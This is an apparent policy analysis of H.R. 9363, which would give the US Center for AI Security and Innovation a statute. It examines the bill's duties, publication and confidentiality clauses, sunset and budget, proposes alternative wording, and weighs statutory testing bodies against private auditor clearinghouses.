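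Recombining the bills would also revive the dispute over state laws, so H.R. 9363 could pass more easily alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been revising the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

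The year-end defense bill is another possible route, since Congress used one to enact NIST's main AI provisions in 2020. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to start debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. According to Lau and colleagues, the AI additions under discussion at the start of December were restrictions on chip exports to China, not codification of the center.

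A defense bill can provide a statutory basis or remove one. The House version would close the Space Development Agency and the Space Rapid Capabilities Office, two military space offices that Congress had set up with some independence and special purchasing powers. Few members will let two small offices decide their vote on a trillion-dollar bill. A codified AI center could be closed the same way, although the bill's opponents would at least have a chance to notice the clause and bargain over it.

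Every bill that has not become law lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and the 29–0 vote will have no formal effect. Democrats will then hold both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, so Obernolte will be in the minority. The center also has Democratic supporters. Foushee co-sponsored H.R. 9363, and George Whitesides, who wrote one of its amendments, now co-chairs a cross-party caucus on AI safety. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it.

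The new majority may be more interested in stronger bodies than in the center. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals including an independent AI safety agency, a testing process led by NIST, and a power for the Homeland Security Secretary to shut down dangerous systems. Of these three, only the NIST testing process would clearly build on the center's work.

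### What H.R. 9363 provides

The most complete text is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which Obernolte offered at the June meeting. It would add a section on the center to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

**Existence.** The Commerce Secretary "shall establish" the center in NIST within 60 days of enactment. It would get its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the abbreviation CAISI, though a line for the table of contents at the end of the text still uses "Standards" instead of "Security". The secretary may study whether to move the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency, and would have to send any such study to Congress.

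**Duties.** The center would have to measure risks to national and economic security, help companies and agencies share information about those risks, and support American leadership in AI. The director would have a longer list of duties, including to:

- evaluate advanced systems from American developers and from those in adversary countries such as China
- set up a process for voluntary testing agreements
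- look for ways to stop attacks on AI systems, such as theft of a model or tricks that get around its safeguards
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards
- compare American and foreign progress

H.R. 9363's most important change to the center's mandate is to require evaluations of companies' models, which are optional under NIST's existing laws. The bill says the director "shall" conduct them, so a secretary who wanted to limit the center to standards work would have to ask Congress. The bill sets no minimum number of evaluations, and it lets the director define which advanced systems count as "covered", in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and others. A narrow definition would reduce the number of systems the center has to evaluate. If the director missed the 180-day deadline for publishing the definition, much of the duty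 would not apply to any system until it was published.

The list reflects the priorities that Lutnick set in 2025. The 2024 House bill was meant to support research on the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, but the new substitute does not contain the word "safety". The substitute also leaves out the authentication of AI-generated content, which Lutnick had dropped and the June draft would have restored. A later administration could revive such projects under a catch-all clause that lets the director take on other work that serves the center's purposes, but it could not neglect the listed projects to make room.

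**Powers.** The bill gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. Developers could go on refusing tests.

**Publication.** The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to. The director must also follow NIST's normal review procedures for anything the center publishes, but only as far as the director finds them practicable and appropriate. This review might discourage a political appointee from rewriting a finding, since NIST reviewers would see the change, but it gives the reviewers no power to get a report released.

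The confidentiality clause could make publication harder than it is today. Any information that a developer shares would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center could not make it public without the developer's consent. Existing law protects only trade secrets and confidential business information, a narrower category. Suppose the center tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives useful instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The finding is the center's own, but the developer could argue that publishing it reveals something about the model it shared. A court might disagree, but a cautious director would probably ask for consent first, which would give the developer something close to a veto.

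The same clause bars federal, state and local governments from using shared information to regulate the developer's related activities, which makes it safer for companies to cooperate. It partly conflicts with Obernolte's view that evaluations should help build a toolbox for regulators, because regulators could use the center's methods but not what it had learned from a particular company.

**Staff.** The secretary could hire as many ordinary employees as the budget allowed, plus up to 15 experts outside the normal civil service rules. Those experts could earn as much as the vice president, which is well above usual government pay but far below what leading AI companies offer. Fifteen people would not be enough to test every major model in depth.

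**Access.** The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the science office. The director could also exchange information and staff with similar institutes abroad, which would give the center's cooperation with its British counterpart an explicit basis.

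Every year the secretary would send two committees of Congress a report on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages, and on new AI capabilities that affect security. The bill does not require the secretary to publish the report.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice the center's current maximum, for fiscal 2027 through 2032. But the whole section expires five years after enactment. If the bill became law on 15 December 2026, the section would expire on 15 December 2031, two and a half months into fiscal 2032, and the authorization would not cover the rest of that year. The section would last through fiscal 2032 only if Congress enacted the bill after September 2027.

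The expiry date matters more for politics than for budgeting. A law enacted this December would protect the center when a new president takes office in January 2029, but would expire before the January 2033 inauguration. The June draft's three-year limit would end that protection 11 months into the presidential term that begins in 2029.

A sunset clause also means that the center's supporters would need the votes to renew the statute, whereas a permanent statute would stay in force unless opponents had the votes to abolish the center. If the statute expired, the secretary could continue the center under NIST's general laws. The center would then be back in its present legal position, and developers would lose the clause that protects the information they had shared.

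### Would the bill have prevented what happened?

Suppose Congress had passed this text in December 2024, a month before Trump took office. We can then check the events of the next two years against its wording.

The bill would have helped most against the threat of abolition in February 2025. Lutnick could not have closed the center with a press release, and a court could have enforced his specific duty under the statute. Because the bill gives the center continuing duties and requires an annual report, he could have argued only weakly that "shall establish" meant setting up the center once and then being free to close it. He would have had a better argument if he had kept the center open with three employees, since the text sets no minimum size. Lutnick chose to keep the center anyway, so this protection would have changed nothing in 2025.

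The bill would have blocked the renaming in law, but the Trump administration might have used the new name anyway. It was already calling the Defense Department the Department of War before the House voted this July to make that name official.

If Obernolte's bill had been law in 2025, it would have allowed most of the changes made to the center's tasks when the center was renamed. The bill, which he wrote a year later, includes the tasks on Lutnick's list. It would still have required a secretary with very different aims to evaluate American models.

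The bill would not have stopped the government from firing a new director within days, as happened in April 2026. It requires the secretary to appoint somebody qualified but gives the director no fixed term and sets no conditions for dismissal. Under American law, an official who can appoint someone can normally also dismiss them unless a statute provides otherwise.

The bill would not have ended the vacancy either. It gives the secretary three months from enactment to appoint a director, and a first appointment in early 2025 would have met that deadline. Even if the duty revives whenever the post falls empty, it would be hard to prove that the secretary had broken it without a new deadline. The post needs no Senate confirmation, so the legal time limit on acting officials would not apply, and the head of NIST could also have served as acting director indefinitely.

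Because the bill uses the word "may", the halt in publication would have been lawful. A lawyer for the center could point out that the bill gives the choice to the director, not to the secretary or the White House. If officials had ordered a director to withhold a report that the director wanted to release, they would arguably have made a decision that Congress assigned to the director. But a director who made that argument could expect to be dismissed, and by the autumn there was no permanent director to make it.

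The bill would have made informal reporting to the White House easier to defend, because it expressly permits the director to send assessments to White House offices. It neither permits nor forbids those offices to approve or edit findings. The Associated Press report does not make clear whether the offices only received assessments or also approved or edited them.

The clause on access might have helped the center in June 2026, when Trump's order on cyber testing gave the main role to other agencies. The center could have used the clause to claim a right to take part in the process, though that would not have put it in charge of the tests. The government might have replied that the clause did not apply, because an order assigning work to three agencies is not a process that the White House "convened".

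As for the budget, the center would probably have had the same $10 million or less, because the bill authorizes money without providing any.

In this test, the bill would clearly have blocked only the closure of the center, which never happened. It would have partly protected the name and might have given the center a seat in the cyber process. The firing, the vacancy, the halt and the low budget would all have been lawful under it.

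### Which words would change the answers

Most of these gaps are short enough to close with a sentence. The right-hand column contains possible wording, none of which is in H.R. 9363:

| Event | H.R. 9363 | Wording that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closing or emptying the center | "shall establish" | "shall establish and maintain, with at least 40 full-time technical employees" |
| Renaming | "to be known as" | Add "in all official documents and communications" |
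| Dismissal of the director | No rule | "The Secretary may remove the Director only with the approval of the Center's advisory board" |
| Long vacancy | Three months from enactment | Add "and within 90 days of any vacancy; until then the Center's most senior employee shall act as Director" |
| Halt in publication | "may make" evaluations public | "shall publish each evaluation within 90 days", with exceptions for classified information and trade secrets |
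| White House influence | Director "may submit" assessments | Add "No official outside the Center may require a change to a finding, and the Director shall report any such request to Congress" |
| Small budget | "authorized to be appropriated" | "There is appropriated $20,000,000 for each fiscal year" |

The publication duty would do the most good. If the 90 days ran from the end of an evaluation, however, officials could avoid the deadline by leaving every report unfinished. It would be better to start the period at an event they don't control. For a model that a developer submits before launch, that could be the day the model goes on sale. This would also spare the developer bad publicity for a product it might still fix. For a model that is already public, such as DeepSeek's, the period could start with the center's first test.

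The drafters would also have to exclude the center's own findings from the confidentiality clause. Otherwise the duty to publish would conflict with the developer's right to refuse consent, and the government could cite that conflict to justify publishing nothing. Some developers might decline to take part if the clause were changed this way, so Congress might let the center delay publication for a few months while a company fixes a dangerous flaw.

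The administration could still stop the reports by stopping the tests. To prevent that, the duty to evaluate needs a measurable minimum, such as testing every covered model whose developer has a testing agreement with the center. Developers could still end their agreements, but the administration could not quietly end the work on its own.

The rule for dismissing the director depends on the advisory board. It follows the Voice of America law, which leaves the president free to dismiss board members. A president could appoint a friendlier board and remove the director through it. This would take time and attract attention, but it would not be especially hard. H.R. 9363 does not provide for a board, so the drafters would have to create one.

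A weaker option is to make the secretary give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing the director. A similar rule covers inspectors general, who look for waste and misconduct inside agencies. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving that notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not return the inspectors to their jobs. A notice rule for the center might do little more than deter a secretary acting on impulse.

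The ban on changing findings would be open to legal challenge, since the Supreme Court now gives the president broad control over executive officials. The requirement to tell Congress about requests for changes is easier to defend because it discloses how that control is used without limiting it. It might also achieve most of the ban's purpose, since a White House office that wants to soften a report would not want the request made public at a hearing.

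The budget is the hardest to fix by redrafting. House rules generally prevent the Science Committee from reporting a bill that itself provides money, and the appropriators would resent losing control over the sum. The June draft partly avoided this by letting the center spend fees from auditors and large developers without waiting for an appropriation. But the director "may" set those fees, so an acting director who wanted a smaller center could charge nothing, much as Vought requested no money for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. "Shall" would be safer there too. H.R. 9363 would also need a different basis for the fees, because it has no licensed auditors to charge.

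Stronger wording could lose the bill votes. To keep the bill moving, the committee put off even a larger authorization and more experts, which Babin and Obernolte both presented as questions of finding the right number. A limit on dismissing the director would directly restrict Trump, who could veto it, and even the large Democratic majorities in the next Congress fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. A duty to publish looks more promising, because Budd, a Republican, asked in June for publication and it would not restrict anyone's power to choose officials.

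If H.R. 9363 lapses in January, its supporters will lose a unanimous committee vote, but they can change the text before they reintroduce it. The next version can take into account the reports of the publication halt and Budd's letter. Obernolte wrote the bill before those reports had led to any action in Congress, and Budd sent his letter the day after the committee approved it.

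## When is a statute worth its costs?

A statute is most valuable when existing law does not give a government the powers it wants over companies. A statute adds less for a body that tests models only with companies' agreement, and its value then depends on what supporters have to concede to pass it. In Washington, the concession under discussion has been a limit on state AI laws.

### Two separate questions

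Debates about AI safety bodies often mix up whether a law should provide for the body and whether the body should be able to compel companies to do anything. All four combinations exist:

| | Companies can refuse | The body can compel companies |
|---|---|---|
| Created by executive decision, with no statute of its own | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office, using the Commission's powers under the AI Act |
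| Provided for by statute | South Korea's AI Safety Institute | US Federal Trade Commission, which can demand company records |

A government body can sometimes be created without a statute, but it needs one to compel anyone to cooperate. The European Commission created the AI Office without a vote in Parliament, but the Office could not test a model against a developer's will until the AI Act allowed it.

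Legislators can also grant some powers and withhold others. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena evidence but can only recommend safety changes. Legislators could similarly give an AI testing body the right to examine every advanced model but not to block any of them.

### What supporters expect from a statute

Obernolte wants the US center to have a "long-term mission" that carries over from one administration to the next, MeriTalk reported. The center's history doesn't help his case much, because the center kept most of its work through the 2025 change of president without a statute. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributes this continuity to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public.

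A statute doesn't guarantee continuity either. Congress provided for the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, but by February 2026 it had not met in public since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. Obernolte's argument is stronger for a statute that sets tasks with deadlines, because Congress and the public can then see when the government misses a deadline.

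A statute might also help with hiring. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that stability could attract more talent to the center. This matters most for work that takes years, such as running the same tests on several generations of models to see how fast a dangerous ability is growing. The center's funding is poorly suited to such projects. Transformer puts it at about $15 million this year, a third of which is a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

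But a good researcher would probably worry more about how the government treats the center's staff than about whether the center will exist in 2030. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's director, Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. The British institute has no statute, yet it has more than three times the center's staff and a much larger budget, so money probably helps recruitment more than legal status does.

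The best argument for a statute is that tests achieve little if nobody has to act on the results. As Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, "Merely reviewing a model without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight." The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have added consequences. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers could have owed up to $1 million for each day they violated the safety requirements, a penalty that a president can't create by executive order.

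Even without such a law, the executive branch can take drastic action against a developer. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center seems to have tested one of the models a few days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government had no rules about when to take such action or whose evidence it had to consider, and a statute could have supplied both.

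Finally, a statute can make a body answer to the legislature. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the unpublished framework for cyber testing forces outsiders to trust the White House and the companies. People may suspect favoritism when officials approve a model, or a grudge when they reject one.

Congress can already ask questions about a body that has no statute, as Budd did, and it controls the body's funding. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have promised extensive oversight of AI companies and of the administration's dealings with them. But such oversight depends on a majority that wants to embarrass the president. Reports required by law on fixed dates would still be due when the president's party ran Congress.

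### Speed and flexibility

An executive can create a body much faster than a legislature can. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and named its leaders in one step, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, neither Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, nor Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

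A statute can take years to apply even after it passes. California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but one of them does not bar unregistered auditors until January 2029. Nine days later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

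Speed is a good reason to create a body before there is a statute for it. Once the body exists, speed is a poor reason to refuse it a statute, because the body can keep working while the legislature debates, as the US center can go on testing while Congress does.

A more serious risk is that a law will lock in today's priorities. Lau and colleagues report that by November 2026, Trahan was already reworking July's FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their own successors. If Congress had passed the July text at once, adding those duties would have required a second act. The priorities would also depend on who wrote the law. Kratsios would emphasize standards and Obernolte would emphasize evaluations, and whichever lost the argument would find the law hard to change.

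Legislators can limit this problem by letting the director add tasks, as H.R. 9363 does. That helps with new dangers, but it doesn't let the center drop old duties that have become a waste of time. The center's budget is too small to fund many of those.

### The price of a deal in Congress

In the June draft, the center's statute came with a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. But Roll Call reported that California would have lost its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of its law on watermarking AI-generated content.

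Only Congress can offer companies this kind of relief. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he could not cancel them himself, as Butler argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Companies that want a single national rulebook therefore need a statute more than the center does, which gives the center's supporters some bargaining power.

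Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the freeze a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the December panel when discussing a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

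Supporters of a national rulebook also have a case against differing state laws. MeriTalk reported that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses.

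His association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure deserves little weight. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

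The center's supporters don't need to take part in this dispute, since H.R. 9363 leaves state laws alone. In Transformer's view, the freeze left the June draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. If Congress combines the two subjects, Trahan's newer plan to override only weaker state laws would displace fewer state protections than the freeze. Courts or officials would then have to decide which laws are weaker, which could be difficult if, for example, a state required fewer but stricter audits.

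A freeze might be acceptable in exchange for strong federal duties on developers. Accepting one only to get a statute for the center would be a bad trade, because the public would give up enforceable state rules in return for legal protection of a body that has no enforcement powers.

### Do companies cooperate better with a body that has no powers?

Another argument for leaving these bodies weak is that companies will show more to testers who can't punish them. The British institute is the best evidence for this. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that the US center found. The institute's work also informs British regulation, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

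But the US center has no powers over companies either, so weakness alone doesn't explain the British success. Money, staff and access to ministers probably explain more of it.

Voluntary testing also leaves the decision with the companies. Hatheway objects that a safety system shouldn't depend on which chief executive is in charge. The EU tries to make access more routine through its voluntary code of practice. Under the code, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

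A legislature that wanted both access and candor could make testing compulsory and give the power to punish to a different agency. If a developer's staff suspect that a model can help design a virus, they will be more willing to point the testers to the right questions when the answers don't go straight to someone who can fine the company. The law would still need an exception for immediate danger, and developers would trust the testers less if that exception were broad.

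### Designs that cost less

Congress could pass a much shorter statute than H.R. 9363. In a few sentences, it could require the Commerce Department to maintain a center, evaluate the most capable AI systems for serious risks and publish the findings. Such a law would stay current longer and give legislators less to fight over. However, a commerce secretary who wanted to avoid a subject could interpret "serious risks" to exclude it. It would be safer to name a few dangers that the center must always test for, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave the rest open.

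If the concern is that the law will become outdated, a review date is better than a sunset clause. Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office to report after four years on whether the center's duties still made sense, and the law would stay in force in the meantime. Congress might ignore the report, however, whereas under a sunset clause it would have to decide whether to renew the law.

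Sunset clauses are better suited to concessions that one side accepts reluctantly. The June draft would have ended both the center's statute and the freeze on state laws after three years. The center's supporters should ask for a deal in which only the freeze expires.

A duty to publish could cover methods as well as results. According to the critique in Homeland Security Newswire, some details would help attackers, but there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluators' criteria. If the center had to publish its criteria, outside researchers could apply many of them to models already public, even when officials withheld the center's findings.

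A fixed term for the director would probably achieve less. If the president can dismiss the director without a reason, a four-year term only sets the latest date the job can end, and Burns could still have lost the job after four days. The term would help somewhat when the government changes, because a new president would have to dismiss a sitting director openly instead of filling an empty post.

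Multi-year funding would do more for the center's work. NIST can already keep research money it hasn't spent by the end of the year, but it doesn't know how much Congress will provide the next year. If Congress approved three years of funding at once, the center could rent computing power on longer contracts and hire people for projects that last longer than one budget year. A later Congress could still cancel the remaining money, as Congress did with the Corporation for Public Broadcasting.

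Supporters would have to persuade the appropriators first. Transformer's sources said a House rule kept the Science Committee from authorizing more than $20 million a year for the center, because the Appropriations Committee had set that ceiling.

### Evaluators outside government

Some proposals would move part of the testing out of government. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published in September, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. One is *Slaughter*, and another is *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws. The memo therefore wants private auditors to do the evaluations, under a new federal clearinghouse:

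1. The clearinghouse accredits auditing firms that meet minimum standards.
2. Developers that opt in pay fees, which fund the auditors.
3. The clearinghouse assigns an auditor to each audit, so the developer can't choose its own.

Assigning auditors is the most important part. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* draws its warning from the 2008 financial crisis.

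Banks paid rating agencies to judge packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could hire a more compliant agency. Scholl expects AI auditors to face the same pressure. Under the clearinghouse system, a developer could not choose a more compliant auditor, but it could decline to join.

The clearinghouse would also be vulnerable to the problem it is meant to solve, because it would be a federal body with a budget and a head. A president who wanted friendlier audits could start by replacing the people who assign the auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit manage the money instead. A president would have less control over a nonprofit, but a nonprofit could not make a reluctant company pay.

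The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* also proposes a government-funded laboratory with a private operator. Such a laboratory could compete with industry for staff, and a president could not dismiss its researchers directly, since they would not be federal employees. NIST already sponsors a center of this type for cybersecurity, so the Commerce Department could probably set one up without a new law. The department would still control the contract and could decline to renew it.

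Some people think private audits are not enough. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Her point applies equally to government testers without powers.

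Private auditors would not make the US center redundant. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, supports independent auditing but wants the government to build its own capacity to evaluate AI as a backstop. If an auditor passes a model that others consider dangerous, someone with the skills and access has to be able to repeat the test.
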